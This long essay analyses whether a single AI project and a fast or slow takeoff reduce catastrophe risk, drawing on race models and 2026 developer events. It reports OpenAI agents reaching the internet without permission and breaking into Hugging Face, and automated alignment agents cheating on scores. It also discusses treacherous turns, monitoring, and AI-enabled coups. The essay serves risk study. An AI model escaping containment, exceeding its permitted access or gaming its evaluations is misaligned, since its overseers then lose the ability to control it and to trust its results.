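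Suppose each round of finding and fixing flaws halves the chance that a project's system causes a catastrophe. A developer who needs three months per round gets eight rounds in a two-year takeoff and none in a two-month one. By the earlier calculation, a lone project loses its advantage over five careful ones once its risk is about 4.5 times each of theirs. Missing two rounds would make its risk four times as high, and missing three would make it eight times as high, which cancels the advantage over five projects and nearly all of the advantage over ten. If each round removes only a quarter of the risk, the advantage over five lasts until the lone project has missed six rounds.

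Nobody has measured how much a round of correction helps, and it can't fix a flaw that never becomes visible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which flaws would appear early enough to correct, and who could notice them.

### What people can do with more time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe safety research done today as nearsighted. Researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have a period when they knew much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

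The pair thought a second effect might matter more. Once the danger looks close, concern could spread through society until it matches or exceeds the support for work on climate change. The amount of safety work might then grow to hundreds of times everything done before. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred times as many people can't finish it a hundred times sooner. But the pair expected the quantity of good work to outweigh this, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential research. They gave no data for either multiple.

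In a slow takeoff, companies would also do some of this work for commercial reasons. Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* (2022) that alignment problems would turn up in ordinary products well before AI reached human level. In a fast takeoff, more of the work would fall to the few people who were already worried about catastrophe.

Outsiders also need time to respond. Governments usually regulate after something has happened, and then they have to draft a rule, pass it and find people to enforce it. The 2020 forum post on takeoff speeds adds that in a slow takeoff, other people may be able to see that a project is becoming dangerous and step in. When one small project takes off quickly, everyone else depends on that team's ability to prevent a disaster.

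Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to leave several powerful AI systems in different hands. They weren't sure this was good overall, but it would make the world less vulnerable to a flaw in any one system. In particular, it would reduce the damage from a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough.

They concluded that people should push towards a slow takeoff whenever they have the chance. A neuromorphic AI, one modelled on the brain, would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, but for the same reason it might also be worse at improving itself. Since a slow takeoff seemed so much better to them, they even suggested that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic design.

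### Time before the takeoff and time during it

Researchers lose little from a short takeoff if they do the technical work during a long wait beforehand, as the few supporters of a fast takeoff hope.

Two outsiders who reconstructed OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff replied that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, though neither was fully convinced by the case as a whole. They argued that researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, legislators have something definite to respond to, and ordinary people get used to each generation of AI before the next arrives. Developers can also use each generation to help align its successor, which is more likely to work if the gap between the two is small.

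How much more valuable a month during takeoff must be to justify a slower but earlier takeoff depends on the timelines being compared. If a month during takeoff is worth w months beforehand, a ten-year wait followed by a two-month takeoff gives 120 + 2w months of useful time, while a five-year wait followed by a two-year takeoff gives 60 + 24w. The slower takeoff gives more useful time once w is above about 2.7, even though superintelligence arrives more than three years sooner. If Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right that safety work becomes several times more valuable when researchers can see the real design, w could easily be that high.

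The same reasoning can count against pausing early. One reader guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware. If that's right, a six-month pause in AI development now would mean losing about three months later, because hardware would keep improving during the pause. The pause would then do more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

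Another reader objected that no company can just choose a slow takeoff, because speed depends mostly on the technology. That limits how much anyone can act on the argument, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff safer.

### Small steps and clear thresholds

Slow progress could also make people careless. The 2020 post points out that the longer AI improves without a catastrophe, the more its critics sound like alarmists. By the time the danger is real, people may depend on AI too much to want to stop. The writer could imagine AI becoming like nuclear power, with strict safety rules that everyone accepts, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. But they thought it more likely that people would stop listening to warnings.

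A sudden danger with a clear threshold might get more attention. The post's examples are the fears that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere and that a particle collider at CERN would cause a global catastrophe. In both cases, the threshold was the moment someone would set off the bomb or start the collider. Scientists took both fears seriously enough to investigate, and concluded that a runaway reaction in the air was not "likely" and that the collider gave "no basis for any conceivable threat". The writer inferred that people might also halt an AI project that posed this kind of risk, provided that the arguments were clear and nobody could easily show the risk to be very small. When capabilities rise gradually, researchers may take each step without checking it carefully.

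The examples are only partly encouraging. Nobody knows whether either project would have stopped if the answer had been less reassuring, a limitation noted in the post. The physicists also knew where the threshold was and could calculate what would happen there. An AI developer may not know which training run will set off a fast takeoff, and no comparable calculation can show whether the resulting system will be aligned. If the developer works in secret, nobody outside the project will know there is something to check.

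When progress is gradual, developers can also set thresholds in advance, as OpenAI does for dangerous capabilities in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. When the company found in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the policy committed it to pausing development while it worked on safeguards, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

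Many small steps can add up to a large risk. Ten steps that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe carry almost 10% together, about the same as one leap with a 10% chance. The small steps are safer only if people learn enough from the early ones to make the later ones less dangerous. The 2020 post says engineers probably would, and judges a slow takeoff safer on the whole.

### Whether lessons carry over

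In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe an argument for developing AI quickly. Researchers often can't tell whether a result from a weaker system will hold for a stronger one, so they need to study the most advanced systems. They may also need those systems to do some of the research. If alignment research advances mainly when AI does, slowing AI down also slows alignment research and gains little.

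The two philosophers present this as part of the case for racing, which they reject. They think racing would undermine safety research and leave less room for caution.

The argument is stronger against a long wait than against a slow takeoff. If researchers can learn only from advanced systems, ten years with weak ones won't help much. But they also need time to study each new system before the next one makes their results out of date, and a fast takeoff gives them the least time to do this. Results can go out of date quickly even now. In the simulated test that Anthropic ran after its own models' break-ins, models released within a few months of each other differed greatly in how often they were willing to do serious harm.

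A slow takeoff would lose much of its advantage if the worst flaw appeared only once an AI was strong enough to defeat its developers, because studying weaker systems would not reveal it. This is the hardest case for trial and error, but a fast leader would face the same hidden flaw with less time to find a way to detect it.

### AI systems that do the safety research

The most important reply for a fast takeoff is that calendar time may be the wrong measure. If AI makes safety research a hundred times faster, a month could produce about eight years' worth at today's pace. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models that already help build their successors could speed up alignment research just as much.

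In an August experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to retrain a small open model so that it behaved better. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (caving in to what a user believes). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

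An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. A separate AI monitor then checked the code. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The rules banned training on the test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed:

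(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half its gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one test at its starting level scored zero. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, and 82% for deception. They closed only 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

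The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on the same problems. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. It took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

That comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to overtake the people. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

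Another test came closer to a takeoff, which would require a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the frontier has recently advanced that far in about seven weeks. In a fast takeoff, a successor could be much further ahead of the AI that has to align it.

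Chen and colleagues state that their agents need something to measure. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no test for it, and the agents then have nothing to improve. When agents worked on a single test instead of several, their methods didn't carry over to new situations, so the results also depended on people having already built a varied set of tests. The check on general abilities was fairly loose and could miss drops of about ten percentage points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, though never by enough to fail the check.

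A second review confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a misaligned AI doing safety research during a takeoff might be.

The agents were so productive because the training runs took only half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see it reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

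Safety work can fall behind capability research even if AI speeds up most of it. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster, so that a year's progress takes about five weeks. Suppose it also makes four-fifths of safety work ten times faster, but can't speed up the rest, such as watching a system over a long period or getting regulators to agree. A year's safety work, which used to keep pace with capability, now takes about 15 weeks, almost three times as long as the capability progress. Faster agents can't reduce that below ten weeks, because the slow fifth takes that long by itself. A leader without rivals could wait for the safety work to finish, although waiting adds its own risk under some conditions.

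### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The months around the break-in show how long a real correction takes.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an AI agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised access within days, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious the problem was. Staff made repairs and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

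The main break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI later conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

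Correction took much longer than detection. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and admitted that the new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. It also postponed Astra's release. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

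The pause didn't stop all progress. After further limits in August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week, while computing power for other models rose by about 17%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that the increase offset most of the decline, so restricting one model may move research to another.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. Then, in September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models again.

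This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI spent part of it using AI agents to look for more ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

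So the repairs in early July failed within days, and another escape followed about three weeks after the August restart. Each failure was survivable, and each gave OpenAI another chance. The formula used earlier for leads gives an idea of what would have happened to capability over the same stretches of time in a faster takeoff:

| Stretch of time | Length | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every half month |
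|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access to the link with Hugging Face | 55 days | 1.4 times | 12 times |
| That link to the restart of the largest run | 39 days | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| The second pause | 11 days | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |

The first row is the most worrying for a lone leader. Nobody in charge understood the problem during those 55 days, so nobody had a reason to stop. In the fast case, the models in the lab by 20 July would have been 12 times as capable as those that first got out. The staff trying to contain them would have worked no faster than before, and nobody can say whether they would have succeeded.

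The other two rows instead show how far a rival could have advanced while OpenAI stopped training, since a project that stops training doesn't get more capable. A leader with no rivals wouldn't have to worry about this. Having a single project therefore helps with correcting a mistake after someone has noticed it, but doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice.

OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If it meets those targets, its monitoring could catch some failures even in a fast takeoff. But the company adopted them only after the summer's failures showed what its earlier monitoring had missed, and in a fast takeoff it might not have had time to learn from those failures.

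Outsiders also did part of the work. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems, and METR and Redwood investigated independently. A project that kept its systems secret until the end of a takeoff would get much less of this help.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. The Decoder describes the plan as researching in seclusion until the system is safe and mature. To everyone outside the company, the result would look like a sudden jump even if progress inside had been gradual.

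By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure about the straight-shot plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether it was still the plan, he answered "Maybe" and added that he saw a lot of merit in it. His argument for it was close to the second premise. He said that companies in the market have to join the "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, while a company that stays out can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready".

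He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to arrive and because there was value in letting people see the best AI in use. He said reading an essay about powerful AI doesn't affect people the way watching a powerful AI work does. Over the previous year, he had come to "place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He expected AI companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems began to feel powerful.

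Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he didn't see why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that he would gradually release even a system built by aiming straight for superintelligence, and that the only question was what to release first. He pictured releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old who still has to learn each job, partly by trial and error.

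That would give people some chance to correct mistakes, but only after the company had built a system able to learn almost anything. They would have no practice on weaker versions, so the first failures they saw would come from a superintelligence. Sutskever said his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company", but he did not say that it already had.

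## Will a leader use its advantage to slow down?

A project with no close rival has time to find and fix its mistakes, but it may not slow down to do so. The economist Li Gan has modelled this choice in several linked papers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the takeoff itself as well as the number of developers, unlike the race models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

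### Two dangers and one protection

The takeoff in this model starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that period, capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. A lab going at full speed puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. At that speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates, so F rises from 0.5 to 1 in only about the last three months.

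The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. Its hazard, λ, is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S)

- h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of capability F in use. It accrues every month.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger from each jump in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model.
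- F′ is the speed at which capability rises. Before any protection from safety knowledge, the total step hazard depends on how far capability rises and not on how long that takes.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards. A year of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

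Slowing down lets a developer reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also prolongs exposure to the state hazard. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by roughly 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.03, so V is about 0.08, or 8% a month.

### The number of labs and their pace

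A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs. r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize. Each month ahead of a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. The model sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and it equals one half when there are three labs.

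The first term grows with N because a lab that delays removes only its own share of the total hazard but bears the full loss from arriving later. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. If a common rule slows every lab equally, their relative positions stay the same, and another month of delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r.

| Who sets the pace | V needed for another month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
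|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a share of 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot of research.

For a lone developer, N is 1, so the second term disappears and the condition becomes V ≥ r, the same as under the common rule. A lone developer would therefore choose to spend 69 months (nearly six years) on the takeoff and face a 6% risk.

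Having fewer labs is safer in this model because they go slower. At a given speed, the total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs, so a lone lab that finished in 18 months would face the same 75% risk as three labs racing. A single project therefore helps here only if it slows down a takeoff that could have been fast, which counts against pairing a single project with a fast takeoff.

Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds its own fixed hazard, as in the argument about repeated attempts. In that version, a lone lab finishing in 18 months would face a risk of about 37%, half the risk with three labs. But the lone lab would choose to take 55 months, reducing the risk to about 4%. Even when having fewer attempts reduces risk by itself, most of the benefit is lost if the remaining project hurries.

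Technology that allows a faster takeoff also makes rivals race harder. If a full-speed takeoff took nine months instead of 18, the same total danger would be spread over fewer months, so each month of delay would add more exposure and V would be lower. Three rival labs would put everything they could into capability research and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk. A common rule would still stretch the takeoff to 63 months and cut the risk to about 10%. A lone developer would make the same choice.

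The direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages, because the inputs are judgments about a scenario, not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at full speed, which makes the three-lab row an assumption. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

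Publishing research could also remove the race without a single project. If every lab published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and incompletely, and what they published would also help foreign rivals.

### When a faster takeoff is safer

Speed helps in two special cases. In the first, the state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard. The total danger depends only on how long the takeoff lasts, so each extra month adds to it, even if safety research continues. In the second, safety research produces no useful knowledge, so delay only prolongs the exposure. With the model's other inputs, V is then negative at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

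Neither case is very plausible. The first requires an AI that has just automated engineering to be as dangerous as one that surpasses every scientist. The second requires safety research to achieve nothing, but the automated researchers at Anthropic have already reduced many measurable failures in models. A milder version of the second case is more plausible, where researchers learn little about strong systems from working on weak ones.

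Both cases also depend on the danger ending when the takeoff does. Gan assumes it will, and one reason is that a finished AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the finished system stays dangerous, rushing through the takeoff only makes that danger arrive sooner.

### How long a leader can stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a leading country could halt before a rival six months behind caught up. The rival advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas help most when the gap is wide and run out as it closes, so a leader can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the rival had been keeping pace and its own research continues at a constant speed, it catches up after

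lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the rival's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 3.9, the leader can halt for twice its lead. The full model, in which research accelerates, also gives 12 months for a six-month lead.

Leading companies have a harder time because their closest rivals do much more of their own research. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would close the same six-month lead in 4.4 months.

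If the leading country halts alone for 12 months but continues its safety research, the modelled risk to the world is 29%, compared with 80% if both countries race. This result assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other, which is very close to the premise that an aligned leader can stop later failures. For a two-year pause by both countries, Gan reports a risk of 7% with this assumption and 79% without it.

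When the leader slows down also matters. A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader safer, but in the model it raises the risk to the world if the rival keeps racing, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when a less careful rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

A leader can also slow down first and go fast later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then develops AI on the usual 18-month schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If all the spare chips also go to safety research, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is less productive than in the main scenario. Spreading a 12-month delay over the whole takeoff, with safety research's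 share of computing power fixed at 5%, leaves the risk at 47%.

This is the best support in these models for the view that a long wait followed by a fast takeoff is safest. The result depends on early safety knowledge still applying to much stronger systems. Customers would also lose the whole value of two years of service. A lone project might be able to wait that long, but a company with close competitors probably couldn't.

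A less drastic option is to leave the pace of development alone and take chips only from customers. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), this lowers the risk from 75% to 51%.

### A leader that waits for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Above it, they share a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow with the distance above the threshold.

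In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the trailing firm always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed g. The leader gives up its entire lead, so pacing ends with two projects at the frontier instead of one.

Whether the firms behave like this depends on the hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

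| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and pacing isn't |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't |

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example where the rival will never stop racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

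Even under the pacing strategy, the leader never pauses if safety is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed for too long. It would therefore keep racing when it is furthest from being safe.

The paper doesn't cover a single firm, but its formulas extend easily to that case when the hazard above the threshold is constant. When a firm without a rival races, its profits grow at the full rate α, so it holds back only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Two evenly matched firms can sustain restraint if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). At hazards between these values, a lone firm would race even though two firms could agree to go slowly.

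Gan's model implies the opposite, that a lone developer is the most cautious. The results differ because the two models reward speed differently. Gan's developer receives a fixed prize at the end, so hurrying only brings the prize forward. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every gain in capability brings more profit, with or without a rival. A real project would probably want more capable AI to make money, cure diseases or win wars, so having no rivals would remove only one of its reasons to hurry.

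### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, had promised a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, the company changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This puts the argument's second premise into company policy. But a typical model had recently led the frontier for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead that a pause requires.

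In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", arguing that slower progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment and testing. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow only itself. It also cites Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

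On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

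Six weeks is most of a typical lead at the frontier, so a developer can show some restraint even when it has rivals. But the delay is tiny compared with the optimal slowdown in the models. In Gan's main scenario, the risk would fall from 75% to about 74% if one of three labs alone finished six weeks late, and to about 72% if all three did. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and the risk would still be 57%.

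Amodei therefore wants pacing written into law. Agreements between companies raise legal problems as well as problems of trust. The Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, explains that authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September avoids the legal problem because it covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

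Countries could also agree to slow down, but the agreement might not last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would catch up sooner and leave the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the time to respond falls from 12 months to under six after two years. Both sides would need more monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed.

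### Why a lone project might not stop

Even without rivals, a project may be impatient. A lone developer in Gan's model stops slowing down when V falls to r, so its speed depends on its discount rate. The model's results for other cases also show how a less patient lone developer would behave:

| Monthly discount rate | Value today of a payoff of 100 in a year | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
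|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 97 | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.75% | 91 | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.75% | 72 | 37 months | 33% |
| 5.0% | 55 | 28 months | 53% |
| 8.3% | 37 | 18 months | 75% |

A lone project would go as fast as two racing labs only if it valued success a year later at a little over half as much as success now. Ordinary investors aren't that impatient, but a politician facing an election might be, as might a founder who hopes that AI will cure an illness in time. A project that has borrowed heavily may also need income soon. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that these commitments create pressure to move fast. But UA.News reports that the company's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, though there was also good news that day about a stock index and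 a broker's rating.

Suppose a lone developer expects to get nothing if an unknown rival finishes first. A constant monthly chance of that happening has the same effect as adding that chance to the developer's discount rate. If the developer puts the chance at 6% a year, it still takes about 55 months. At 43% a year, it hurries as much as two known rivals would. If projects are secret, the only project at the frontier could therefore still face most of the pressure of a race, because it would have no way to check that it was alone.

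Overconfidence could be just as harmful. Suppose the true risk at full speed is 75%, but a lone developer believes the hazard is a twentieth of its real size. It then thinks full speed carries a risk of about 7%, which is close to the median estimates of 5 to 10% for the risk from AI in surveys of AI researchers. Even though it has no rival and is trying to be careful, this developer would finish in about 28 months and face a true risk of 53%.

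A leader can also be less willing to slow down if it is confident that superintelligence is possible. In the model of competing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing is rational in more situations when neither side is sure of this. A leader in the middle of a takeoff would have little doubt about it.

Even a patient leader with an accurate view of the danger may not know when to stop. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on containing dangerous projects worried that every AI company would see itself as the careful leader. Each could then justify more capability research now by promising to switch to safety later, without knowing when to switch. Someone replied that people who constantly think about the risks should be able to make a reasonable decision, but agreed that setting safety standards in advance would make a pause more likely.

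Even standards set in advance depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows. Gan works through a rule that limits the risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month. Meeting it requires enough safety knowledge to cut the final system's hazard by a factor of 57. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, gaining that knowledge takes at least 17 months with all of the lab's computing power. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for the whole takeoff.

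Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. In the scenario, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed passes through in about three months. A leader that saw no serious trouble in the first 15 months would have very little time left to change its mind.

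## The danger of power concentrated in one project

If the leading project does slow down and its AI does exactly what the project intends, whoever directs the project will have a workforce that never refuses an order and may be more capable than any army or government.

Every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can disobey, leak plans or go on strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. Nobody would trust an obviously disobedient AI with a coup, so progress on alignment makes this kind of coup easier. If the AI's misalignment were hidden, the coup might still succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

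The fourth premise adds to the danger because a leader that can carry out a pivotal act can probably also stop a court, an opposition party or a foreign government.

Power could also shift without anyone plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company might acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. A government that came to rely on the company's systems for critical operations might no longer be able to overrule the company.

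Such power could last much longer than a human regime. Dictators die, and their supporters sometimes turn on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how AI could remove these weaknesses through better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI systems whose values never change. They note that surveillance might also help to catch people plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues add that if a regime controlled only one state, other countries could prevent it from becoming permanent. But if that state was far ahead in AI after a fast takeoff, the others might be too weak to do so.

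### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging all Western AGI projects into one with keeping them spread across several companies, as they are now. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it as a rough research note. The comparison is about centralisation, so it applies at any takeoff speed.

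A merger would leave no Western competitor to race against. Forethought still thinks the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could race each other and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Gan's model supports the point about regulation, since a common rule for all labs led to the same slow takeoff as a lone developer. A merger would also end any competition between labs on safety, including the incentive to examine competitors' systems and publish safety research.

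A single project could either intensify or ease the race with China. Merging the companies would pool their chips, and Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could bring the growth in computing power forward by two years. If this gave the United States a larger lead, the country would have less reason to hurry and could use the lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is especially valuable.

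There are several reasons why the pause might never happen:

- China might merge its own projects in response, possibly more efficiently.
- A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less.
- China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal its models.
- Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop the project just before it succeeded, even with a large lead.

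Suppose a merger brings the American project forward by twelve months, and a Chinese merger brings China's forward by nine. The American lead grows by only three months, while both countries reach dangerous systems at least nine months sooner. If the American project doesn't pause, the merger has shortened the time available for safety work.

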